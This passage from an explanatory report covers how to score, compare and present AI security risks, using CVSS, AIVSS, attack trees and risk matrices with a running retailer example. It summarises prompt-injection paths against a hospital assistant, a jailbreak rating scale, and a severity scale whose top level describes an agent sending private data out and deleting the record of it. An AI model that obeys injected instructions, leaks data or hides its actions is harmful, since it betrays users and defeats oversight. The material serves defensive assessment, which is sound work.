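Unlike AIVSS, CORTEX includes an explicit likelihood and a range, but it is more complex. A team has to choose a weight for each adjustment, and a manager who sees the final score would struggle to tell whether it is high because an attack is likely or because the system falls under strict regulation. Like a loss exceedance curve, the simulation is only as accurate as the estimates behind it.

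The incident records are good evidence of the kinds of failure that happen. They don't show how often a given system fails, because nobody knows how many similar systems ran without an incident. They also don't show that the scores are accurate. Showing that would require testing whether systems with higher scores went on to do more harm, and Muhammad and colleagues don't list such a test among their paper's contributions.

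### Scoring a whole attack with a tree

Nagaraja and Bahsi score complete attacks instead of single weaknesses. They draw an attack-defence tree, a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and, below it, the steps that lead there and the defences that could block each step. Their case study is a hospital assistant built on a language model. The attacker's three goals are to interfere with medical care, leak patient records and stop staff from reaching them.

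Nagaraja and Bahsi score each step of an attack using only the exploitability part of CVSS 3.1, which measures how easy the step is to carry out. Where possible, they take the value from a published CVE that involves a similar attack. They use the easiest step's score when the attacker can choose between several steps, and the hardest step's score when the attacker has to complete several in order. They score impact only once, at the attacker's goal, so that the same harm isn't counted at every step.

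For prompt injection, the attacker first needs a way to send text to the model, such as a hijacked laptop or a stolen password. The easiest way to do this scores 3.89, and so does the injection itself. CVSS counts the 3.89 only once, adds 3.60 for the impact on medical care, and rounds the total up to 7.5.

Thirteen of the study's 15 attack paths score 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute this to studying attacks that are easy to launch over a network and giving each goal one kind of serious harm. Those choices cap the score at 7.5, because exploitability can't exceed 3.89 and impact is always 3.60. The researchers argue that identical scores don't mean identical risks, and that engineers can still use the trees to see where each attack is easiest to stop.

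The scores are more useful when they're used to compare fixes. Protecting the most exposed route to the model lowers the prompt injection score from 7.5 to 6.5, and protecting all the routes lowers it to 5.3. Filters and other guardrails on the prompts alone lower it to 5.9 and can cost less. A hospital that couldn't rebuild its login systems this year would have a reason to start with the guardrails.

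Adding human approval for high-impact actions, on top of protecting every route, leaves the score at 5.3 because the score counts only the hardest step. Nagaraja and Bahsi present this as a way to avoid paying twice for the same reduction, but a second layer of defence does make an attack less likely to succeed. The retailer estimated the likelihood of Finding C at 1% by multiplying three chances, 10%, 20% and 50%. Counting only the hardest step would have given 10%.

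One rule can lower the score when the attacker gains an option. The method treats the final step as complex if at least half of the ways in are complex. Suppose a path has one easy way in and scores 7.5. If an analyst discovers a second, complex way in, the final step now counts as complex and the score drops to 5.9, even though a real attacker would keep using the easy way.

So far, the method has been tested only on the hospital assistant, a system modeled on paper. Nagaraja and Bahsi show that a team can carry out the calculations, but not that the higher-scoring paths are the ones attackers succeed with.

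### Newer scales with a narrower aim

Two more recent proposals are narrower. One, from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, is a CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks. It grades how much capability a jailbreak gives the attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The rating could help a developer compare two jailbreaks, but the retailer would still need to know what either could do to its own agent.

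*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the worst action an agent took during a test. At level 0, the lowest, the agent refuses the injected instruction or finishes the user's task. At level 6, it might send private content to an outside address and then delete the record of sending it. A program works out the level from the agent's logs.

This scale has been tested more directly than AIVSS or the attack trees. On AgentDojo, a public set of tests for attacks on agents, it revealed that an agent was still leaking data despite a defence with no recorded successful attacks. A panel of AI models that graded the same logs mostly agreed with the program on the order of severity, but the models were all weak at grading attacks that escalate over several steps. The retailer could use the scale when it tests its own agent with malicious support messages, and support its impact estimate with the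 behaviour it observes.

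## Agreement: whether different people give the same score

Two careful people can fill in the same scoring form and get different results. In OWASP's goal-manipulation example, half a point on one factor separates High from Medium. Researchers have most directly tested whether a shared scale makes such differences rare by studying CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. They found that people who use it for a living disagree a lot.

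### Agreement and accuracy

Scores can be consistent between people, when colleagues give the same finding the same score, or over time, when one person gives it the same score twice. Neither kind of consistency makes a score accurate. Suppose three of the retailer's engineers put Finding C, the takeover of the build server, at 1% because they all believe nobody can install software there without approval. If anyone can install software there without approval, all three scores are too low.

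If one engineer gives an event a 1% chance of happening in a given year and another gives it 10%, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is also much easier to check than accuracy, because the retailer can compare two people's scores in an afternoon but would have to wait decades to learn whether 1% was a good estimate.

### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of findings that two people rate the same. If an engineer and an analyst each sort the same 100 findings into "urgent" and "can wait", the measure is the percentage they sort the same way.

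| | Analyst: urgent | Analyst: can wait | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer: urgent | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Engineer: can wait | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 5 + 85 = 90 findings, or 90%. But each of them calls only ten findings urgent, so they would agree on most of the list even if they picked their ten at random. The chance that both say "urgent" would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the chance that both say "can wait" would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes 82% agreement by luck alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

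kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The 0.44 describes the table better than the 90% agreement rate does, because the two people agreed on only five of the 15 findings that at least one of them called urgent.

Ordinary kappa counts every disagreement equally, so Low versus Critical counts the same as High versus Critical. A team with several ordered bands can use weighted kappa, which gives larger gaps more weight. No version of kappa detects mistakes that both people make. If attackers later exploited three of the 85 findings that both people had put aside, the kappa would still be 0.44.

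### How consistently people use CVSS

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who had been scoring vulnerabilities with CVSS for an average of 6.5 years. Each scored four of eight vulnerabilities using version 3.1. The researchers focused on three metrics: where the attack comes from, whether it needs a user to do something, and "scope", which records whether the attack affects anything beyond the flawed component.

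About 70% of participants said that an attack on a flaw in the Chrome browser came over the network, and 30% said it was local. Another vulnerability let an attacker plant code on a web page, and the code ran whenever somebody visited. Only 58% said that this attack needed user interaction, although FIRST's published examples count the visit as interaction. Participants split about 60 to 40 on scope for all five vulnerabilities where the researchers examined it, and one participant compared asking people for their opinions to tossing coins.

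A disagreement over one metric can change a finding's priority. A flaw that a stranger can easily exploit over the network to take complete control scores 9.8 (Critical) if no user has to do anything and 8.8 (High) if one does. For EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a scorer could defend either answer on this metric, because the victim clicked on nothing but did have to ask Copilot a question.

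How much people appear to agree can also depend on the measure used. Wunder and colleagues used Finn's coefficient, which compares the spread of the ratings with the spread expected from random answers. The 70/30 split over Chrome gave 0.33, which they class as poor. A split of roughly 60/30 over another flaw gave 0.75, which they class as moderate. The second split was between "network" and "adjacent network", which are neighbouring options, so the coefficient treated the disagreement as small.

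These results probably overstate how much people disagree about CVSS as a whole, because the researchers picked metrics that experts had already called troublesome. The vulnerabilities were ordinary, though, and included the top three types in a 2022 ranking of dangerous software weaknesses. An earlier study by Holm and Afridi, which Wunder and colleagues summarise, found that 38% of participants' scores fell outside the official severity band. CVSS version 4.0 has since replaced scope with separate ratings for harm to other systems and now distinguishes passive from active user interaction, which should settle some of the disputes.

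Nine months after the survey, 59 of the participants rescored two of the vulnerabilities, mixed in with two new ones. The study's best-known result is that 68% of these participants changed the severity band of at least one of their two repeated ratings. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed band. Of these, 27 went up and 24 went down, so the participants had not simply become stricter.

Years of experience with CVSS had no measurable effect on how often participants chose the officially correct values, although an earlier study by Allodi and colleagues found that accuracy rose with experience. Participants who said they used the official documents while scoring did better, as did those who knew more of the rules in them. About 30% had never read the documents. But all the personal factors in the analysis together explained only 12% of the differences in performance, which suggests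 that much of the trouble lies in the questions scorers have to answer.

### Language models as scorers

Demand for automatic scoring has grown because NIST, which runs the National Vulnerability Database, stopped scoring most new CVEs in April 2026. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (Dixit, Dong and Li, 2026) reports that NIST now covers only CVEs that attackers are known to exploit or that affect important government software. A language model can score thousands of the rest without fatigue.

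Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *From Description to Score*, gave six models the written descriptions of more than 31,000 CVEs and compared their answers with the published CVSS metrics. The best model, GPT-5, matched 79% of the metric values, while always choosing the most common value would have matched 57%. On attack complexity, GPT-5 matched 84.7%, but always answering "Low" would have matched 83.9%, so almost all of that agreement could have come from knowing the most common answer.

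The models also tended to make the same mistakes. On the metric for loss of availability, all six were wrong about the same 28.7% of CVEs. When Jafarikhah and colleagues trained another program to combine the six sets of answers, average accuracy rose only from 78.6% to 79.5%. They attribute many of the errors to descriptions that leave out necessary facts, such as the privileges an attacker needs. Models that lack the same fact can easily give the same wrong answer, so unanimous agreement among them is weak evidence that a score is correct.

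Dixit and colleagues trained a small model on CVEs from 2022 and 2023 and tested it on 36,325 from 2024. It chose the official severity band for 69.9% of them and matched all eight metrics for 48.8%. It tended to rate severity too high, labelling 7,568 CVEs Critical when the official database had 4,800. Before training, the score the model gave matched the score implied by its own metric choices for only 3.4% of a sample of 2,000 CVEs. A team can avoid this mismatch by having the model choose the metrics and ordinary software calculate the score.

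Some companies don't want to send their code to an outside provider. *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning* (Rodriguez-Cardenas, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models small enough to run on a company's own machines could predict CVSS scores from short pieces of code. The most reliable model had a mean squared error of about 7, or a typical error of about 2.6 points, which is enough to turn a 6.5 into a 9.1.

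The best models of late 2026 are much stronger than these and would probably make fewer errors, but they can't recover a fact that nobody wrote down. The tests also measure agreement with official scores, which people assigned. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that analysts dispute and revise those scores. A model may therefore lose marks for a correct answer. The retailer could sensibly use a model as an extra scorer and look into any finding where the model and the staff disagree.

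### Where 272 AI experts disagreed

The MIT AI Risk Initiative has collected one of the largest sets of expert ratings of AI risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks, ranging from discrimination to AI-assisted weapons. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

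For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely each was by 2030 if nobody took new precautions. The top level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or something comparable. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. The table shows the five with the highest average severity.

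| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Average chance of catastrophe | 95% interval for that average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5% |
| Competition between developers | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1% |

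The severity scores are nearly identical, even though the average chance of catastrophe is much higher for the first risk than for the last. The intervals show how precisely the study measured each average, not the range of expert opinion, which was far wider. About 120 experts claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities. For a group of that size, the published interval implies a standard deviation (a common measure of spread) of roughly 25 percentage points. Since no answer can be below zero, a spread that wide around an average of 21.5% means that many experts must have put the chance close to zero while others put it very high.

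Saeri and colleagues confirm that, when rating severity, the experts disagreed most about how much probability to give to catastrophe. They found more disagreement about risks with no track record, such as misaligned AI and the concentration of power, than about risks like cybercrime, where past losses offer some guidance. Each expert could name three top concerns from the full list, and only 26.8% named the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks.

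The experts also rated how vulnerable different groups are to each risk. The study counted a rating as a consensus if most experts chose the median (the middle answer) and at least 90% of answers fell within one point of it. Ratings of "extremely vulnerable" met this test 81% of the time, and ratings of "moderately vulnerable" only 14%. Part of that gap comes from the test, because a median of 5 on a five-point scale already means that at least half the experts chose 5, whereas a median of 3 can come from answers scattered on both sides.

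Even if the panel had agreed unanimously, it could have been wrong about the chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with a proven record.

### Anchors

An anchor is a concrete description or number that fixes what a point on a scale means. The best evidence for anchors comes from research on probability words. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu, Por and colleagues tested how people in 24 countries read the terms used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. The panel defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90%, but readers took its terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than it intended. Their readings were closer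 to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared beside the word.

If one colleague at the retailer reads "unlikely" as 5% and another reads it as 30%, they will calculate expected losses of $100,000 and $600,000 from the same $2 million leak. The form should therefore print the probability range next to the word. A definition in a separate manual is less useful, since many of the CVSS users had never opened theirs.

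Anchors for impact are harder to write because they have to cover different kinds of harm. The MIT scale puts more than a million deaths at the same level as "authoritarian lock-in", and Saeri and colleagues concede that the two may not be equally bad. The scale also leaves a gap between severe financial losses, which end at $10 billion, and catastrophic ones, which start at $100 billion. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to use the highest level if a risk could cause several types of harm. This rule removes one source of disagreement, but an expert who thinks only of money may still rate a risk lower than one who thinks of elections.

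Wide bands can make people agree without making the scores more useful. On the MIT scale, a loss of $1 million to $100 million is "substantial", so Finding A at $2 million and Finding C at $15 million get the same rating. The retailer's staff would rarely disagree about either rating, but the ratings would not help them decide which finding to fix first. A team that reports high agreement should also report how many of its findings share a band.

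### Observable criteria

*Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) proposes replacing broad judgements with 64 factors that an assessor can check. To rate the likelihood of a biased decision, for example, the assessor asks whether anyone has tested for bias, how diverse the affected people are and how often similar incidents have happened. As a rule of thumb, a rating starts at 1 and rises by one for each factor that applies. A system with many users and very sensitive, very valuable data therefore gets an impact of at least 4 out of 5.

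Colleagues can settle whether a test took place by looking for the results, and different departments can answer the questions they know most about. But two people can still disagree about what counts as "many users" unless the form gives a number. Counting factors also gives each one equal weight, so the rating may not reflect the size of the harm. If "many" meant more than 1,000 customers, cutting the agent's access from 40,000 records to 4,000 would not change the impact rating.

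Murphy and Matthews say that organisations still need to test the framework in practice. The CVSS results are a reason for caution, because CVSS already breaks severity into separate questions and people still split 60 to 40 on one of them. Dividing a judgement into parts helps only if people understand each part the same way. The retailer could check this by having two people answer every question for ten old findings, and could then rewrite the questions on which they differ.

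### Independent scores and written reasons

The first number people hear tends to pull their own estimates towards it, a bias psychologists call anchoring (unrelated to the anchors on a scale). Colleagues should therefore write down their scores before anyone discusses them. Just over half of the CVSS users said that co-workers always or often reviewed their scores, but a reviewer who has already seen the score is not giving an independent opinion. Independence matters because combining opinions adds little when they share the same errors, as with the six language models.

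The MIT study used separate, anonymous scoring but didn't compare the results with those of an ordinary meeting, so it can't show how much the procedure helped. The case for written reasons is stronger. When experts rated the risk that AI systems themselves might suffer, their comments showed that they had understood the question in different ways, which the scores alone would not have revealed. Saeri and colleagues left those ratings out of their main charts and warned readers not to conclude from the low scores that the experts thought the issue unimportant.

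Suppose three of the retailer's staff score Finding A separately and arrive at 5%, 15% and 40%. In their notes, all three put an attacker's chance of success at 50%. They differ only on the chance that someone targets the agent, which they put at 10%, 30% and 80%. The person who wrote 80% counted every odd message from a bored customer, while the person who wrote 10% counted only organised criminals. Once they agree on what "targets" means, they can score it again. If they still differ, the team should record the range, because an average would hide the disagreement.

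### Scoring again after a change

A team should score a finding again whenever the model, a tool or a permission changes, since any of these can alter the likelihood or the impact. But scores can change even when the finding hasn't, as 43% of the repeated CVSS ratings did after nine months. If the retailer scores Finding A from scratch after each update, it won't know whether a new result reflects a change in the agent or inconsistent scoring. It should keep the old reasons in view and change only the inputs that the update affects. To measure how much scores drift on their own, the team can use a blind second scoring, in which people can't see their earlier answers.

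### When people bend the score

Some disagreement is deliberate. A product owner who wants to launch next week has a reason to score low, and a security team that feels ignored has a reason to score high. Murphy and Matthews point out that a high rating can delay a release or require spending on controls. There is little evidence on how often people skew scores for these reasons, but in a mild case from the CVSS survey, one participant admitted arbitrarily choosing "physical" as the attack vector to force the result down to Low. The participant may have honestly thought the weakness was minor, but the score would have misled readers about how the attack works.

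An owner can easily lower a score by claiming strong defences. Finding A scores 9.3 (Critical) on AIVSS when its defences are weak, but 6.2 (Medium) if the owner ticks "strong mitigation". Murphy and Matthews suggest a formula that allows even larger reductions. It multiplies likelihood by impact and then by (1 − control effectiveness ÷ 5), so an owner who rates the controls 5 out of 5 reduces any risk to zero.

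A security team can deliberately inflate a score by pairing the worst-case impact with the likelihood of an ordinary leak. For Finding A, entering the $11 million worst case would raise the expected loss from $300,000 to $1.65 million. Each number is defensible by itself, and a manager who sees only the final figure is unlikely to notice the mismatch.

Requiring evidence for each input makes both tactics harder. An owner who claims strong mitigation should attach the test that shows it, and a team that enters $11 million should say how often a leak costs that much. Murphy and Matthews expect documented evidence to discourage careless or optimistic scoring, because a reviewer can check it later. But people can see from a published checklist which answers produce the score they want, so the owner shouldn't be the only scorer.

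The retailer could have someone with no stake in the launch score a random sample of each owner's findings without seeing the owner's scores. If the differences come from honest inconsistency, the owner's score should be higher in some cases and lower in others, as happened in the CVSS follow-up. If the owner's score is lower in 18 of 20 cases where the two differ, chance is a poor explanation, because 20 fair coin tosses would give 18 or more heads only about once in 5,000 tries. The owner may still know something about the system that the other scorer doesn't, and the written reasons should show whether that is so.

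## Explaining a score to alarmed and to dismissive colleagues

Most people who have to act on a score had no part in producing it. Some will find the risk terrifying and others will call it hype, and "12 out of 25" is unlikely to change either group's mind. Both reactions judge the risk as a whole, while two-factor scoring gives colleagues something narrower to argue about. If two people each estimate how likely the event is and how much harm it would do, they may find that they disagree on only one of those estimates, and they can use evidence to settle whose is closer.

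This works only if the disagreement really is about an estimate, and if somebody can get the evidence in time to be useful.

### An executive and a viral screenshot

As an example of Finding B, the embarrassing text, suppose a customer gets the retailer's support agent to write a limerick mocking the company's slow deliveries and posts a screenshot. By lunchtime two million people have seen it, and an executive wants the agent switched off.

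The security lead asks the alarmed colleague how likely she thinks the incident is to happen again within a year. She says it is almost certain, which agrees with the team's estimate of 90%. They disagree only about the impact. She thinks it would cost millions, while the team estimates $20,000.

The retailer can check this within weeks by comparing orders, closed accounts and complaints after the screenshot with those in a normal period. If it usually makes a gross profit of $400,000 a week, a 5% drop lasting one week would cost $20,000, as the team assumed. The drop would have to last about 17 weeks for Finding B's expected loss to match the $300,000 for Finding A, the leak of customer records.

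The executive could still be right. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, set out to explain why events that technical experts consider minor sometimes cause strong public concern and substantial economic harm. The team may have counted only staff time and apology vouchers, while the executive knows a large supplier is deciding this month whether to renew its contract. If losing the supplier is a realistic result, the team should raise the impact score.

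The screenshot may also be evidence of a different problem. An agent that writes whatever a stranger asks for might also reveal customer records if asked cleverly enough. The security lead should test for that before telling anyone the limerick is harmless.

### Why one example can outweigh the statistics

Vivid examples are especially persuasive to people who feel personally involved. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of 61 papers on whether anecdotes or statistics persuade people more. Anecdotes had more influence when emotional engagement was high, for example because a threat was severe or affected the reader, and statistics had more when it was low. *How anxiety leads to suboptimal decisions under risky choice situations* (Yang, Saini and Freling, 2015) links anxiety to relying on a single remembered event when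 better statistics are available. The executive may therefore take the order figures more seriously a few days after the screenshot spreads than on the same afternoon.

Some kinds of risk also seem worse than others with the same expected loss. In 1978, Fischhoff and colleagues identified two qualities that shape how people see a hazard. One is dread, which is strongest for hazards that seem catastrophic and uncontrollable. The other is how unknown the hazard is, meaning how new or hard to observe it is. Sokolowska and Rey repeated the study with 382 people and 24 activities and technologies, including modern concerns such as fake news (*The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, 2025). The two qualities appeared again in the averaged ratings, but individual ratings supported them only modestly. They are therefore a better guide to how a whole workforce will react than to how one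 executive will.

Sokolowska and Rey also found that people who saw large benefits in an activity tended to see little risk in it, and vice versa. An executive who never wanted a chatbot may overrate every finding about it, and an engineer who depends on free software may underrate the dangers of downloading it. Colleagues' opinions of the technology are worth asking about separately.

There is less evidence that people dread cyberattacks in particular. Gomez and Villar (2018), in *Fear, Uncertainty, and Dread*, argue that people have little experience of serious attacks and fill the gap with preconceptions. In their first experiment, 120 students from outside computing read about cyberattacks on power plants and rated how threatening cyberspace was. The average rating was 5.5 on a ten-point scale where 5 was neutral, which doesn't suggest dread. Gomez and Villar also inferred the students'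 mental shortcuts from these ratings instead of observing them directly.

### An engineering head and a clean record

The retailer's head of engineering dismisses Finding C, the takeover of the build server by a poisoned model package. His team has downloaded free packages for five years and nothing has gone wrong. He accepts that a takeover would cost $15 million, but he doesn't believe one will happen, so this dispute is about likelihood.

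Five clean years are weak evidence in his favour. At a 1% yearly likelihood, a company would have a 95% chance of getting through five years unharmed, and even at 10% a year it would have a 59% chance. If the team had initially thought 0.1%, 1% and 10% equally plausible, the clean record would lower the chance that 10% is right from one in three to just under one in four. It would take about 300 clean years to make a 1% likelihood look implausible. The scarcity of recorded prompt injection incidents should be interpreted with similar caution. The company's record also covers only takeovers that somebody noticed.

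The team can learn more in an afternoon by checking who can install software on the build server. The team's 1% estimate assumes a 20% chance that a poisoned package, once downloaded, runs there. If strict approval rules justify cutting that chance to 2%, the likelihood falls to 0.1% and the expected loss to $15,000, the lowest of the four findings. The engineering head would then be right about the priority, even though his reason was weak. If anyone can install anything and the chance should be 80%, the likelihood rises to 4% and the expected loss to $600,000, twice that of Finding A.

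The build server's logs may also contain a near miss, an event that could easily have ended badly but didn't. If they show that security tools blocked a malicious package last year, the engineering head may take this as proof that the defences work. In Dillon and Tinsley's *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), students and NASA staff rated a project manager about as highly when the manager's decisions led to a near miss as when they led to a success. In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose riskier options than people who didn't.

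Dillon and Tinsley concluded that near misses made people feel safer without necessarily changing their estimate of the probability. This is a good reason to ask the engineering head for a percentage before and after he sees the log. The team estimated that the tools had an even chance of missing that package. The log entry shows that the first two steps of the attack have already happened once, since the package was downloaded and reached the build server.

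Near misses don't always make people complacent. *Heuristics and biases in cyber security dilemmas* (2013) reports two experiments. In one, people with a near-miss experience chose safer options when the outcomes were framed as gains. In the other, where the outcomes were framed as losses, people who recalled losing data in an attack chose more safely than those who recalled a near miss, and people who recalled a false alarm chose less safely than the near-miss group.

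How people interpret a near miss probably explains some of the difference. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier on Security, 2015) quotes research by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, who found that people underestimate later danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. The security lead should therefore explain how close the attack came. If the tools recognised the package only because of an update that arrived the same morning, the engineering head needs to know that.

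### How well people read a risk matrix

Both conversations are harder if colleagues misread the chart. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments that tested this, with quotas to match participants to the UK population by age and sex. Participants answered questions about hypothetical flood risks. Some questions were easy, such as how likely a risk was. Another 18 asked them to compare risks, for example by choosing which of two had the larger cut in likelihood. To answer these, they had to understand that the steps on the scales were unequal, with each likelihood level about five times the one below.

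In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw a standard matrix with rectangular cells, a matrix with square cells, a "logarithmic" matrix whose cells grew towards the top right, or a paragraph of text. They did well on the easy questions, averaging between 6.5 and 6.8 out of 8 with every design. On the comparisons, the averages out of 18 were 7.6 for the standard matrix, 7.2 for the square one, 7.75 for the logarithmic one and 7.2 for the text. Only the people who saw the logarithmic matrix scored significantly higher than those who read the text, by about half a question.

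The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, also varied the labels. Some people saw levels numbered 1 to 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The explanation of each level appeared either in a separate key or in the chart or text itself. The table gives the average number of correct comparisons out of 18.

| Design | 1 to 5, separate key | 1 to 5, built in | 1 to 625, separate key | 1 to 625, built in |
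|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard matrix | 7.60 | 7.84 | 10.32 | 10.86 |
| Logarithmic matrix | 7.40 | 8.36 | 10.10 | 11.05 |
| Text | 7.23 | 7.09 | 10.91 | 9.19 |

The new labels raised the average from 7.6 to 10.4, while the shape of the cells made little difference. For some questions, people had to say how many times more likely one risk was than another, which they could read straight off the new labels. The improvement remained when Sutherland and colleagues left those questions out. Even with the new labels, people got about 42% of the comparisons wrong.

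The Winton Centre, where the researchers worked, says that its redesigned matrix, which combines the growing cells with the new labels, raised scores from 7 to 11 out of 18. Most of the improvement came from the labels. HM Government's *National Risk Register* (2020) used the growing cells but labelled its impact levels A to E instead of using the new labels.

The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) shows likelihood and impact on levels 1 to 5, with a percentage range beside each likelihood level and a word such as "Catastrophic" beside each impact level. A single set of numbers for impact would be misleading because the register's bands for deaths rise roughly fivefold at each level, while its bands for economic damage rise tenfold. Scoring level 5 as 625 times level 1 would fit the deaths but understate the economic damage.

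The 2026 register assesses malicious risks such as cyberattacks over two years and other risks over five. A 5% chance is about 2.5% a year over two years but about 1% a year over five, yet both have the same place on the likelihood scale. A presenter should print the period next to the percentage.

The retailer could label its impact columns 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, because its dollar cutoffs rise tenfold. Its likelihood cutoffs rise unevenly, so percentages would be clearer there. Colleagues who already use matrices may benefit less from these changes. In their first experiment, Sutherland and colleagues found no effect of design among experienced users, though they had too few experienced users to rule out an effect. The participants worked alone on abstract floods, so the results can't show whether a better matrix would settle an argument at work.

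### Colours, numbers, ranges and scenarios

The same score can look very different depending on how the team presents it. Suppose the retailer multiplies likelihood by impact and colours results from 1 to 5 green, 6 to 14 yellow and 15 or more red.

| Format | Finding C, the build server | What the reader may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Green | The possible $15 million loss |
| Number | 1% a year, $15 million | How uncertain the 1% is |
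| Range | 0.1% to 10% a year, $15 million | Which part of the range is most plausible |
| Scenario | An engineer downloads a free model, and hidden code in it tampers with the software the company ships | How likely this is |

Colour is quick to read, but it discards the most information. Findings A, B and D would all be yellow, although A's expected loss is 15 times D's. Colours may also distort decisions about what to fix. Proto, Recchia and colleagues (2023), quoted in *Color and Risk Evaluation*, found preliminary evidence that people prefer to move a risk across a colour boundary even when another fix would do more good. According to the Winton Centre, highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias.

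For example, the retailer could spend the same money on either of two fixes. The first lowers the likelihood of a $50,000 loss from 20% to 5%, which cuts expected loss by $7,500 a year and moves the finding from yellow (6) to green (4). The second lowers Finding A's likelihood from 15% to 5%, which cuts expected loss by $200,000 a year but leaves the finding yellow, because its score drops only from 12 to 8. A manager who wants fewer yellow cells would choose the first.

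The effect did not appear consistently in further analyses, so Proto and colleagues are cautious. They suggest leaving colour out when the aim is to inform, and say it might help when the aim is to persuade people to act. Evidence that colours affect judgement through emotion is also mixed. *Beyond Associations Between Color and Emotion*, a review of experiments, reports no effect in 28 of 50 results from studies that showed people red before an achievement task.

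Numbers let colleagues compare findings and check the arithmetic, but their format matters. Pighin and colleagues (2023) found that people could make different choices when "1 in 100" was rewritten as an equivalent such as "10 in 1,000", though the effect disappeared when one option was better by a wide enough margin. Sutherland and colleagues gave every probability the same denominator in their second experiment, because people confuse "1 in 500" with "1 in 100" more easily than with "5 in 500".

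Some colleagues will pay little attention to the numbers in any format. Peters, in *Numeracy and the Perception and Communication of Risk*, reports that less numerate people rely more on their emotions and on whether they trust the experts. A scenario may help them understand the finding, but it can also make the event seem more likely than it is. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (2025), which combined earlier studies, found that stories increased perceived risk, while the effect of statistics depended more on the circumstances. If the security lead tells a gripping story about Finding C and gives only a number for Finding A, the story could determine how colleagues rank the two.

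The best way to present each finding in a meeting is probably a short, plain scenario followed by its numbers and range. The UK's 2026 guide does much of this for a future pandemic. It gives a likelihood of 5 to 25% and an impact of "catastrophic", describes a disease that leaves up to half the population ill, and notes that the true share could be higher or lower.

For Finding C, the security lead could say: "Malicious code in a free model package could take over the build server. We think the chance of this happening this year is about 10 in 1,000, but it could be anywhere from 1 to 100 in 1,000 because we haven't checked who can install software there. It would cost about $15 million, and we have $5 million in the bank."

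### False authority, hidden uncertainty and values

A number can still make a guess seem more reliable than it is. A colleague who would challenge "we think this is fairly serious" may accept "12" without asking where it came from. Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge that labels such as 625 could make an imprecise assessment look exact, but they consider vague words a greater danger because people interpret them differently.

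Collecting colleagues' own estimates before showing them the team's helps here too, as does assigning someone to find faults. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* explains that in the UK's national assessment, outside experts challenge the scores and point out areas of uncertainty. The retailer's engineering head would be a good challenger for Finding C, since he knows the build server better than the security team does.

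Uncertainty is harder to present because each side can pick the end of the range it likes: the engineering head will remember 0.1%, and an alarmed colleague will remember 10%. The presenter should show where the decision would change. Finding C has a higher expected loss than Finding D, the runaway usage bills, if C's likelihood is above about 0.13% a year, and a higher expected loss than Finding A if C's likelihood is above 2%. If the only question is the ranking, there is therefore no need to settle whether the figure is 0.5% or 1%. To put C below D, the engineering head has to believe that a takeover would happen less than once in 750 years at the current level of risk.

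People can agree completely on the estimates and still disagree about values. The executive might accept the $20,000 estimate for Finding B and still want the agent switched off, because the next screenshot could show it insulting a grieving customer and she thinks no decent company should risk that. Showing her the order figures again would not address her objection. Fischhoff describes many of the complications of such controversies in *Risk*, a guide to them written for a US National Research Council committee.

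The security lead can test for this by asking the alarmed colleague what figure would change her mind. If she would leave the agent on if the screenshots cost less than $50,000, they are still arguing about impact. If no figure would change her mind, the team should record her objection separately instead of inflating the impact estimate until the score supports it. Whoever is responsible for the company's standards can then decide whether to forbid the agent from handling bereavement messages, regardless of the expected loss.

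The score also contains value judgements, since Finding A's $2 million leaves out most of the harm to customers. The presenter can show the number of people affected, 40,000, beside the $2 million, but managers will still have to decide how much to spend to protect them.

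## Alarm fatigue: what happens when too much is urgent

Even a well-explained finding may get little attention if it is the fiftieth urgent one that week. Scoring is supposed to prevent this alarm fatigue by letting people set minor findings aside and keep responding to serious ones. A scoring system that marks too many findings as urgent could make the fatigue worse, and AIVSS rates seven of OWASP's own ten examples Critical.

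### False, unimportant or simply too many

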